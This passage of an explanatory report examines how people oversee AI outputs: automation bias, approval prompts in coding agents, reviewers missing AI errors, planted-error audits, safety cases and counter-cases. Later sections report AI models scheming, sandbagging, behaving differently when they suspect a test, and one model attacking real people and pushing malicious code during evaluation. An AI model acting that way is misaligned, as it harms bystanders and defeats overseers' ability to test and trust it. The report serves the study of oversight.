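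The experiment doesn't show that teaching people about known errors is useless, because its "negative" examples were predictions in which the system had little confidence, not ones it had got wrong. Learning that blurry photographs cause trouble doesn't help users much if they can't tell which of the next 15 predictions are affected. Participants also never learned whether a prediction was right, so they had little chance to improve with practice.

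Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. Which set of 15 cases a participant saw explained about 30% of the variation in calibration, but this probably overstates how much participants learned from the cases. Most of the calibration measures compared a participant's ratings with the system's performance on the cases that participant saw. If everyone had rated every prediction at 70%, people who saw the system get 70% of cases right would have looked well calibrated, and people who saw it get 50% right would have looked overtrusting, even if nobody had noticed how accurate it was. The set of cases explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the raw ratings.

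The study measured opinions, not whether anyone acted on a prediction. Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were almost interchangeable, which suggests they didn't distinguish the three ideas. A more useful test for the CT software would show radiologists real scans the software got wrong, grouped by cause, such as motion, recent surgery or a particular scanner. It would then measure how many similar errors they caught in new scans, compared with colleagues who had seen only the software's average accuracy. The test should also count how often each group rejected correct results, since seeing only errors could make radiologists distrust all the software's results.

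### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An interface can require users to record their own answer before it reveals the AI's. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing* technique because it makes people think about the case instead of starting from the AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such techniques can reduce over-reliance. Ventura and colleagues add that they can also improve the joint performance of person and AI, even when the interface already provides explanations.

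The heart-sound trial found no such benefit. Half the physicians classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds, while the other half saw the AI's answer first. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, those who decided first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, in the opposite direction to the one Schlicker and colleagues predicted. But with only 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance. The trial is better evidence that deciding first didn't help much than that it did harm.

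Deciding first gives people an independent opinion but no reason to keep it when the AI disagrees. The first answers of the physicians who decided first were about as accurate at the end of the trial as at the beginning, but the physicians often abandoned them. In the last block, the AI was wrong about every sound. Each sound had only two possible classifications, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer replaced a correct classification with a wrong one.

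Switching was a sensible policy for anyone who believed what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone, an AI is right 96% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. The physician should then expect the AI to be right in about 86% of their disagreements. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, it is right in only 27% of them, and the physician should stop switching. The hard part was noticing that the AI had changed, which no one can tell from a single case.

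Counting disagreements would have revealed the AI's drop in accuracy. The same physician would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 2.2 of every 10 recordings. In the trial, they would have disagreed on about 2.6 in the first block, 4.4 in the second, 5 in the third and 8 in the last. If the AI were still 96% accurate, eight or more disagreements in ten would happen about once in 5,500 blocks. But the physicians' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, so they may have taken the disagreements as evidence that they were performing badly themselves.

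The main value of asking for the user's answer first may therefore be the record it creates. The interface could count how often the radiologist and the AI disagree, and alert the radiologist or the hospital when disagreements become unusually common, though the trial didn't test this. A rise wouldn't show which of them was wrong, but it would be a reason to check both sets of answers against later scans.

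The trial and the earlier research don't necessarily conflict. Having to think first may help someone who tends to accept the AI's answers without thinking, but it won't do much for someone who has thought about the case and still believes that the AI knows better. Deciding first also takes time, so it makes most sense where users have expertise and errors are serious. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that deciding first may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, which would be a reason to do it even if it didn't improve today's decisions.

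### Approval prompts

AI agents raise a further problem because they act as well as answer. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since a user who read every prompt would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were fine.

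Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

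The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Programmers might be more careful with their company's database. But the low stakes don't readily explain why the testers caught so much less later in a session. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish these results, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with "auto mode", where an automated classifier decides which actions to allow.

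The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers refused six of the 116 it allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may give the agent different work.

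Frequent prompts can also drive people to switch off the protection. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve certain commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. The increase in auto-approval among experienced users may therefore partly reflect irritation rather than greater trust.

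Users pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of them probably preferred another approach and hadn't found a mistake in the plan. Still, a programmer is more likely to have an opinion about whether to rewrite a database than about each command involved in doing so.

Clicking through approval prompts without reading them is less foolish than it looks, because reading a prompt can cost more than it saves. Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer's time is worth $90 an hour, so reading a prompt for ten seconds costs 25 cents. If one command in 5,000 would do $1,000 of damage, and careful reading catches 80% of such commands, each reading saves 16 cents on average. Now suppose a filter shows the programmer only the riskiest 1% of commands, and these include 90% of the dangerous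 ones. About one prompt in 56 is then dangerous, and reading each prompt carefully saves $14.40 on average. The programmer also sees a hundredth as many prompts, so repetition dulls their attention less.

The remaining 10% of dangerous commands would run without anyone seeing them. The filter therefore has to be good at recognizing danger, and the programmer needs backups and restricted permissions in case it misses something. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on.

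## Why do people who check AI outputs miss errors, and what helps them?

A programmer who approves an agent's commands checks them while trying to finish a piece of work, whereas the job of an output reviewer, such as the senior radiologist in the head-CT example, is to check. Reviewers are useful only when the AI's output is wrong, because approving a correct output changes nothing.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

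Suppose the CT software reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong. One reviewer approves every result. Another corrects 15 of the errors but also wrongly overturns 15 correct results. Both finish with 980 correct results, or 98%, even though only the second reviewer caught any errors.

Two other measures distinguish the reviewers. *Accuracy when the AI is wrong*, or the catch rate, is 0% for the first reviewer and 75% for the second. *Accuracy when the AI is right*, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer also gets right, is 100% for the first and 98.5% for the second. Researchers can calculate both measures for people who never saw the AI's answers, to see how many of its errors those people could have corrected.

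Overall accuracy can also rise without any improvement in checking. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed a 2022 experiment in which people who could chat with an AI answered difficult questions better than either people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if careful questioning of the AI had produced the higher accuracy.

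Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer on the rest. Someone who knows 30% of the answers, and follows an AI that is right 75% of the time on the others, will score 82.5%. That beats the AI, but this person will never catch an error on a question they couldn't have answered alone. (Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the data fit this explanation without proving it.)

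### What AI help did to reviewers' judgments

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Many of the tasks resemble overseeing AI, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction or whether an AI's message was deceptive. Three people judged each item with each kind of help, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

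Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. They often made mistakes on different items. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78% of items.

People were more useful as a check on Sonnet than you would expect from their accuracy. They corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did on seven of the eight sets of tasks, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. On one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

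Shi and colleagues also tested two forms of AI help. In the first, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Form of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
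| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Of the roughly 1,370 items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups answered about 500 correctly, while groups with Sonnet's help answered only about 280. The groups with help offset most of this loss with gains on items that Sonnet got right, where a reviewer has no error to correct. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the first form of help made little difference and that the second was an improvement.

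Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They recruited people for each condition separately, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also judged whether the AI was right by the answer it gave on its own, which could differ from the advice people saw. For example, on two sets of factual questions, the AI could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped a person. This may partly explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy on one of those sets by 26 points.

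### Anchoring on the AI's answer

The most likely explanation for these results is *anchoring*, where people start from an answer they've been given and move too little from it. When Sonnet's list included the correct answer but Sonnet ranked a wrong one higher, people choosing from the list picked the correct answer only 11% of the time in the deception task. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't just following it. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive.

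In one conversation, an AI gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's preferred answer was that the denial was truthful, and two of the three people who saw its suggestions agreed.

Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts of a task to people, but on a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions itself. People therefore mostly reviewed a chain of Gemini's conclusions, each of which made the next seem more reasonable.

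Anchoring can persist even when people make a serious attempt to check. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first stated how confident they were in each choice. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

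GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants ended with about 74% accuracy, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. Researching the questions made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI, and one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

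Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that an AI's answer is right if the search would probably have missed an error. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a nonexpert's search finds a contradiction for one in five of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right should rise only from 75% to 79%.

Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but these made no difference. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its research questions would lead a nonexpert in a useful direction. GPT-4 is an old model, and lawyers or surgeons would have done better in their own fields, but reviewers who know less than the system they review are in much the same position as these freelancers.

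### Whether it matters that the answer came from an AI

People might anchor on any answer, whoever gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, which of them were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the proposal too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers told some teachers the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

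When the proposal was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.38 points away from the fair mark, compared with 1.58 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

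The 5 was 3 points away from the fair mark. Teachers left nearly half of that error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, and slightly more when the mark was labeled as coming from an AI. Hiding the source of a recommendation from reviewers would therefore remove only the small additional error caused by the AI label.

It is unclear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a harsh AI as competent, but in their study teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. The effect appeared only among younger teachers and those confident with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they give no reason to assume that people who are comfortable with AI make better reviewers.

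### Rare errors and long sessions

The teachers in this experiment saw one exercise, and it always contained an error. Most reviewers check many outputs and find few errors, which makes each error easier to miss. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. They know it best from visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people who label data for AI systems. As targets became more common, people missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. In one condition where 10% of items were targets, people missed more than half of the targets. Taking a majority vote didn't help there, because it fails when most voters miss the target.

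Reviewers may miss rare errors because they are responding reasonably to the odds. Suppose a radiologist checking scan readings notices a faint shadow that is ten times as likely to appear on a misread scan as on a correctly read one. If half of all readings were wrong, the chance of an error would be 91%. If only 2% are wrong, the chance is 17%, and a radiologist who wants to be right as often as possible will approve the reading. But a 17% chance of a missed bleed is too high to ignore. A hospital that judges its reviewers by overall accuracy therefore encourages them to miss rare errors.

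People also miss more errors as they tire. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people get worse at detecting a rare signal the longer they watch for it, a decline researchers call the *vigilance decrement*. This may be why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, though by then they may also have learned to expect no danger.

### Errors that need outside facts

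Even a rested, attentive reviewer will miss an error if nothing in front of them reveals it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos. A biology video wrongly placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, rather than before it. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. The AI grader that the researchers were testing caught the mistake.

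A textbook or a biologist would have helped, but more time with the video would not. Similarly, a senior radiologist may need the patient's records to tell whether a bright spot on a scan is fresh blood or the result of recent surgery. An organization should therefore ask what its reviewers need to know to recognize each kind of error, and make sure they have that information.

Dong and colleagues also measured how often the experts caught errors made by the AI grader. The experts first rated each video on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

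The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers analyzed and with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. These detection rates are probably higher than they would be for errors like the one about DNA, because the researchers excluded planted errors that the experts couldn't check from the video.

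The experts changed their own ratings only 21% of the time when the AI's score was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that people can recognize a bad output without acting on it. But these experts had recorded their own rating before seeing the AI's, so an expert who rejected a planted error was often right to keep that rating.

An example from Shi and colleagues' study supports the concern better. All three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions about one message gave the wrong answer, but they were less confident than the unaided raters, who gave the right one. They seem to have doubted the suggestions but followed them anyway. A hospital could give reviewers an option besides approving or overturning a reading, such as sending it to a colleague with a note about what looks wrong.

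### When help worked

AI help made reviewers more accurate in a study of court filings. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a *default judgment*, a win without a trial. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles check up to 30,000 such requests a year. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

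They then built an assistant that judges whether a filing meets each legal requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. Software checks that each quotation appears in the filing, and the reviewer can open the page with the passage highlighted. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Students with it made 47% fewer errors about the date of the last payment and whether the claim was too old, 62% fewer about the balance of the debt, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They also worked about 26% faster.

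Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer sound filings. The published rates imply that, when checking the balance of the debt, unaided students missed 3 of the 14 defects and wrongly rejected 26 sound filings in 204 reviews. Students with the assistant missed 2 defects and wrongly rejected 9 sound filings. Fewer wrong rejections are valuable to the court, but they show little about whether the assistant helps people find defects. The best sign that it might comes from the requirement that the company ask for no more than it originally claimed, where students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 defects and unaided students caught 11.

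These figures describe errors in the filings, but a reviewer of AI outputs also has to catch the assistant's own errors. Students caught most of them, but unaided students tended to judge those same points correctly slightly more often, so even here AI help seems to have lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. It helped overall because the assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement.

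*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a form of help that avoided this loss. Participants checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI assistant that could search the web. Ten groups of participants saw different parts of the assistant's work. The study focused on 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant judged only 60% of these correctly, while unaided people judged about 69% correctly.

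People who saw only the assistant's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. When the assistant's verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided people, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right, at about 85%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The two effects roughly canceled out. Showing the verdict with the assistant's confidence, but without its evidence, also led people to follow wrong verdicts.

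### Whether checkable sources explain the difference

Whether people had sources they could check would explain much of this. The law students could open the filing and read the date of the last payment, and Jain and colleagues' participants could read the quotations. Sonnet's suggestions about whether a message was deceptive came with an argument but no source to check. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers could use the internet, but few of them could have recognized the passage that answered a question about surgery.

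But showing sources doesn't cancel the influence of a verdict. Jain and colleagues' participants did worse on cases the assistant got wrong when they saw its reasoning and verdict with the evidence than when they saw only the evidence. The court assistant also showed its verdict, and Worledge and colleagues didn't test versions without the verdict or without quotations. The law students might have improved almost as much by accepting every recommendation. For the balance of the debt, the assistant alone was right 94% of the time, students who used it 95%, and unaided students 86%.

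A source also helps most when it can settle the question. A quoted date shows when a debtor last paid, if no other page contradicts it. But a quotation from a website may be genuine and still be irrelevant or out of date, and no quotation can show that a document is missing.

Evidence that contradicts an AI agent may be the most useful kind for a reviewer checking its work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyze the records of 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of these cases no agent acted on it. The original mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, long before its effects were visible. A reviewer who reads only the final answer would have little chance of finding it. A tool that picked out the conflicting evidence might help,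 though the researchers didn't test one with human reviewers.

The best form of help can change as reviewers improve. When Jain and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with people who had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing people the evidence no longer helped, and adding the assistant's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organization that tests a review tool on new staff should test it again once they have experience.

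### Planted errors

A hospital can't judge its reviewers by the errors they report, because it doesn't know how many they missed. Dong and colleagues' method avoids this problem by planting known errors. The hospital could take past scans with a settled diagnosis, attach a wrong reading to each and mix them with the ordinary work. It would have to keep these cases out of patients' records and tell the reviewer about each one soon afterwards.

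Planting errors also provides enough of them to estimate a reviewer's catch rate. If a senior radiologist rereads 50 scans a month and 0.8% of the readings are wrong, as in the earlier example, only about five errors will turn up in a year. Planting five a month would add 60 a year. If the radiologist's true catch rate is 60%, the measured rate will usually fall between 48% and 72%. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to rank colleagues of similar ability.

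Those 60 errors would also raise the share of wrong readings from 0.8% to about 10%, which should make the radiologist more alert. The increase probably wouldn't be enough on its own, since some of the people who labeled data missed more than half of their targets at that rate. It could also cause more false alarms, so the hospital should count how many correct readings the radiologist overturns.

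Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are all obvious, the measured catch rate will overstate how often people catch real errors, as Dong and colleagues' results for larger and smaller errors suggest. Real errors discovered later are a good source, but they leave out the kinds of error that nobody has ever noticed.

### Workload limits

Reviewers also need enough time. Los Angeles court staff spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment, while the research assistants who audited the cases took about 14. Worledge and colleagues drew 92 of the requests in their sample without regard to the outcome. The court granted all 92, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Unaided law students with up to ten minutes and a checklist caught 73% of such defects, though the checklist and the training may have helped as much as the time.

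Checking 30,000 requests a year would take about 7,000 hours at 14 minutes each, compared with 2,000 hours at four minutes. A court without enough staff time for this has to choose which requests to examine closely. Extra time also does little to help reviewers who can't use it well, as with the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study. In Shi and colleagues' study, AI help did not consistently make people more accurate on the tasks where it slowed them down the most.

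Sending reviewers only the outputs about which the AI is unsure can limit their workload. Jain and colleagues gave people only the 280 sentences (15%) about which the assistant was uncertain, and accepted its verdict on the rest. Several people checked each uncertain sentence using the assistant's evidence. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. Reviewers also encountered errors more often, because the assistant was wrong about 40% of the sentences they saw and only 12% of all sentences.

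But nobody reviewed the sentences the assistant was confident about, and these contained more than half of its errors. The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even the best rule for choosing between the person and the AI was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using whichever was more accurate overall. A hospital that sends its senior radiologist only the scans its AI is unsure about should therefore add a random sample of those it is confident about.

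### Feedback

Reviewers can't learn from errors they never hear about. A hospital that plants errors knows the answers in advance, so it could tell a radiologist within minutes that the reading was wrong and show where the bleed was, while the radiologist still remembers the scan.

The evidence that feedback would raise catch rates is mostly indirect. Jain and colleagues' participants became more accurate between experiments, but the more accurate ones may have been more likely to return. The people who rated the skin-cancer system got no feedback and didn't improve. Feedback could also do harm if reviewers heard only about the errors they missed, because they could miss fewer by overturning more readings. They also need to know how many correct readings they overturned.

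## What should evaluators and auditors demand before they accept a claim about a system?

A senior radiologist who checks a reading can compare it with the scan. An outside evaluator has to judge a broader claim, such as that the CT software is safe to use as a second reader. Most of the evidence comes from the company making the claim, which chose which scans to test, which results to report and which patients to leave out.

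Reviewers have good reason to start from doubt, which means demanding more evidence, not assuming that the software is bad. Suppose a company runs five independent tests, an unsafe product has a 50% chance of passing each one, and the company reports only its best result. An unsafe product will pass at least one test about 97% of the time. The reported pass is almost no evidence of safety to a reviewer who doesn't know about the other four tests, so reviewers should ask for a list of every test the company ran, including those the product failed.

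Reviewers add the most when they look where the company didn't. Its engineers have already searched for the faults they expected, so a sympathetic review would mostly repeat their work.

### Safety cases and counter-cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear energy rely on them. A safety case divides the main claim into narrower claims that together imply it, then supports those with evidence. The claim that the CT software is safe as a second reader might rest on three narrower ones: it works on the hospital's scanners, its false alarms don't slow radiologists down much, and radiologists still read every scan carefully.

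Laying out the argument this way helps reviewers find its weak points. They call a doubt that could overturn a claim a *defeater*. They can also build a *counter-case*, a structured argument that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. In a counter-case for the CT software, a reviewer might cite experiments on automation bias as evidence that radiologists will skim unflagged scans and miss bleeds they would otherwise have caught. The reviewer can send the company back for more evidence by showing that it hasn't ruled this out, without having to prove that it will happen.

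### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried these methods on a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case concerned *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming AI could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how it is running. It then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

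Six people reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. Two of them then each searched half of the argument for defeaters and criticized the other's work. The team also came up with its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues recommend doing this before reading the developer's analysis, to avoid anchoring on it.

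Many of the problems were in the wording of the claim. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but didn't define severe harm. The reviewers had to supply their own definition: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind limited the safety case to "internal deployment", and the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory, and whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research. Reviewers should settle such questions before looking at any test results, because they can't judge whether evidence supports a claim until they know what the claim means.

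The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise about stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

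Knight Capital is the weaker example, since its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold. Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate harm. But an AI could presumably make the same kind of change to cause an outage deliberately, and DeepMind worded its main claim to cover all severe harm.

Finally, the reviewers built three counter-cases. One argued that DeepMind's tests couldn't support its conclusion because the tests of situational awareness were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested, and DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

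Another counter-case challenged the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had compared the AI to an employee without specifying who would oversee it or how. An AI works faster than an employee and can produce more than people can read, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. Its overseers are also subject to automation bias, fatigue and time pressure.

The last counter-case was that testing the product isn't enough, however good the tests are. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, companies must also show that their processes for building, changing and monitoring the product are sound. DeepMind expected the conclusion of its safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. During that time, however, it would be trying to improve planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but could also invalidate the safety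 case. The reviewers therefore want developers to state in advance which observations would invalidate a safety case.

The review is better evidence that outsiders can find real gaps than that this elaborate method is the best way to find them. Many of the main concerns were already in the reviewers' combined notes from their first reading. Some good points in those notes were later lost, such as the objection that DeepMind's argument treated an AI as either able or unable to scheme, when it might be partly able. The reviewers also held what may have been a research paper to the standard of a release decision. They praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, regard its gaps as typical of the field, and don't claim to have shown that the model was dangerous.

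### How much a passed test should reassure

Bayes' rule shows how much a reviewer should learn from a passed test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is unsafe. The available test detects 80% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. The chance that a system is unsafe after it passes is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.3%.

Of 1,000 such systems, 20 unsafe ones and 855 safe ones would pass. If the test detected only 30% of unsafe systems, 70 unsafe ones would pass, and the chance that a passing system is unsafe would be 7.6%.

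| Unsafe systems the test detects | Chance system is unsafe after a pass | Chance system is unsafe after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

The test in the last row fails safe and unsafe systems equally often, so its result should not change anyone's mind. A single pass would bring the chance below 1% only if the test detected more than 91% of unsafe systems.

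Evaluators should therefore ask for a test's detection rate as well as its result. One way to estimate that rate is to run the test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If the test catches 24 of 30, its true detection rate is probably between about 60% and 90%, so the chance that a system that passes is unsafe is between about 1% and 4.5%. This range assumes that a real unsafe system would be as easy to catch as the ones the researchers made.

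### Models that recognize tests

An AI model that recognizes a test may be harder to catch misbehaving. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties people need to monitor these systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

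The test may still detect more than 4% of unsafe models, because a model that wonders whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. If suspicion makes no difference, the detection rate stays at 80% and the chance that a model is unsafe after a pass stays at 2.3%. The detection rate would fall to 30% if suspicion of a test led five in every eight unsafe models that would otherwise be caught to behave well, which is quite possible when suspicion is this common. If every unsafe model that suspected a test behaved well, a single run would catch only about 3% of unsafe models. A pass would then leave the evaluator's 10% estimate almost unchanged, so the chance after a pass could be higher than 7.6%.

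To narrow this range, evaluators need to know how much suspicion changes a model's behavior. For its published assessment of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal state during automated audits. It reported that in 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test in a way that influenced a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a blogger writing as cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

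Improvements are harder to interpret when a model may know it is being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found the earlier Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. The newer models might have been better trained, which would be good news, or more aware of the evaluation, which could make their higher scores misleading.

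A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

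Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thought the situation wasn't real. The arithmetic supports giving failures more weight than passes. If a test has a 30% detection rate, a failure raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 10% to 40%, while a pass lowers it only to about 7.5%.

More tests before release may not solve the problem if the model recognizes those as tests too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that such tests are still necessary but shouldn't be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, preparing for incidents and regularly renewing permission to operate. Observing real use helps because a model can't safely dismiss it as a test, but evaluators who wait for it learn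 about some failures only after those failures have done harm.

### Effective challenge

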